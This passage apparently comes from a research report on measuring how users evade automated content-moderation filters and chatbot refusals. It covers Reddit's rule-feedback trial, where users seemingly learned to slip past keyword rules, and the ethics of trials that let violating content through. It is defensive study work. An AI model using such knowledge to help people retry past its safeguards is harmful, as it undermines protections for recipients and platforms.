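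Reddit has tested feedback from keyword rules. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) studied 97,616 users in 33 communities. Half of the users saw a message if a post they were drafting broke a moderator's rule, and the message could also prevent them from submitting it. Treated users submitted 13% fewer posts, and Reddit's automated tool removed 34.9% fewer of their contributions. Removals by human moderators did not change significantly.

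Among people who submitted at least one post, however, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from the treated group. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think some users learned from the messages how to get past the automated rules, leaving moderators to catch their posts. They also warn that the comparison may be biased because it leaves out everyone who gave up. That bias could explain the whole increase. If the feedback made 15 of every 100 users give up, all of them with harmless posts, and changed nothing else, removals per remaining user would rise by 18%.

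### Allowing violating content in an experiment

Any trial of evasion has to let some violating content through, and it may harm recipients who never agreed to take part. The control group adds no new risk, since its users get the system they would have had anyway. For the treatment group, the operator should make the system more consistent than the current one, not less. Either change would test the hypothesis, but making the system less consistent would deliberately let more violating content through.

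Ethics review has to happen early enough to change the trial. Before its trial, Twitter consulted its privacy, policy, legal and research departments and had a team look for ways the experiment could go wrong. Yale's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies only after the filters had been running for months, so its review could not have changed the filters or who got them. Nextdoor did let the researchers control the analysis and decide whether to publish, a safeguard that OpenWeb's study lacked.

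Asking every user for consent would alert them to the test, but communities can agree on their members' behalf. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested a chatbot that talked to people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit. The researchers contacted moderators of 58 communities and discussed the risks with those who were interested. Seven communities took part. The communities in Reddit's feedback trial had also agreed to join. Communities that volunteer may have unusually active moderators, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

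An operator can avoid some of the harm with simulated delivery, in which the sender sees a message as sent but nobody receives it. This protects recipients and still lets the operator see whether the sender keeps trying. But a sender who gets no response may become suspicious, or send the message again for that reason alone. The operator would also be deceiving users, including some whose messages were permitted. Grüning and Katsaros note that the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to tell authors when they remove or demote content, so simulated delivery may not be lawful there. It suits chatbots poorly, because the user wants the reply and a harmless substitute would reveal that the request had failed.

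Another option is to run the trial only on low-severity policies, such as those against mild profanity or minor spam. The trial would still measure how real users behave, and a leak would do little damage. However, someone who wants to swear may give up after one block, while someone seeking help with a serious crime may try for weeks. A trial on profanity could therefore miss a behavioural effect that exists for high-severity policies.

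Replaying logged traffic through the new systems can measure the mechanical effect and the change in wrongful blocks without exposing users to the new systems, although chains that end at the first success complicate both measurements. It can't measure the behavioural effect, because the users in the log never saw the new verdicts. Replay is still the sensible place to start. If it shows that repeating the first verdict would stop almost no successful retries, a live trial would test only whether users change their behaviour, and would need tens of thousands of users in each group.
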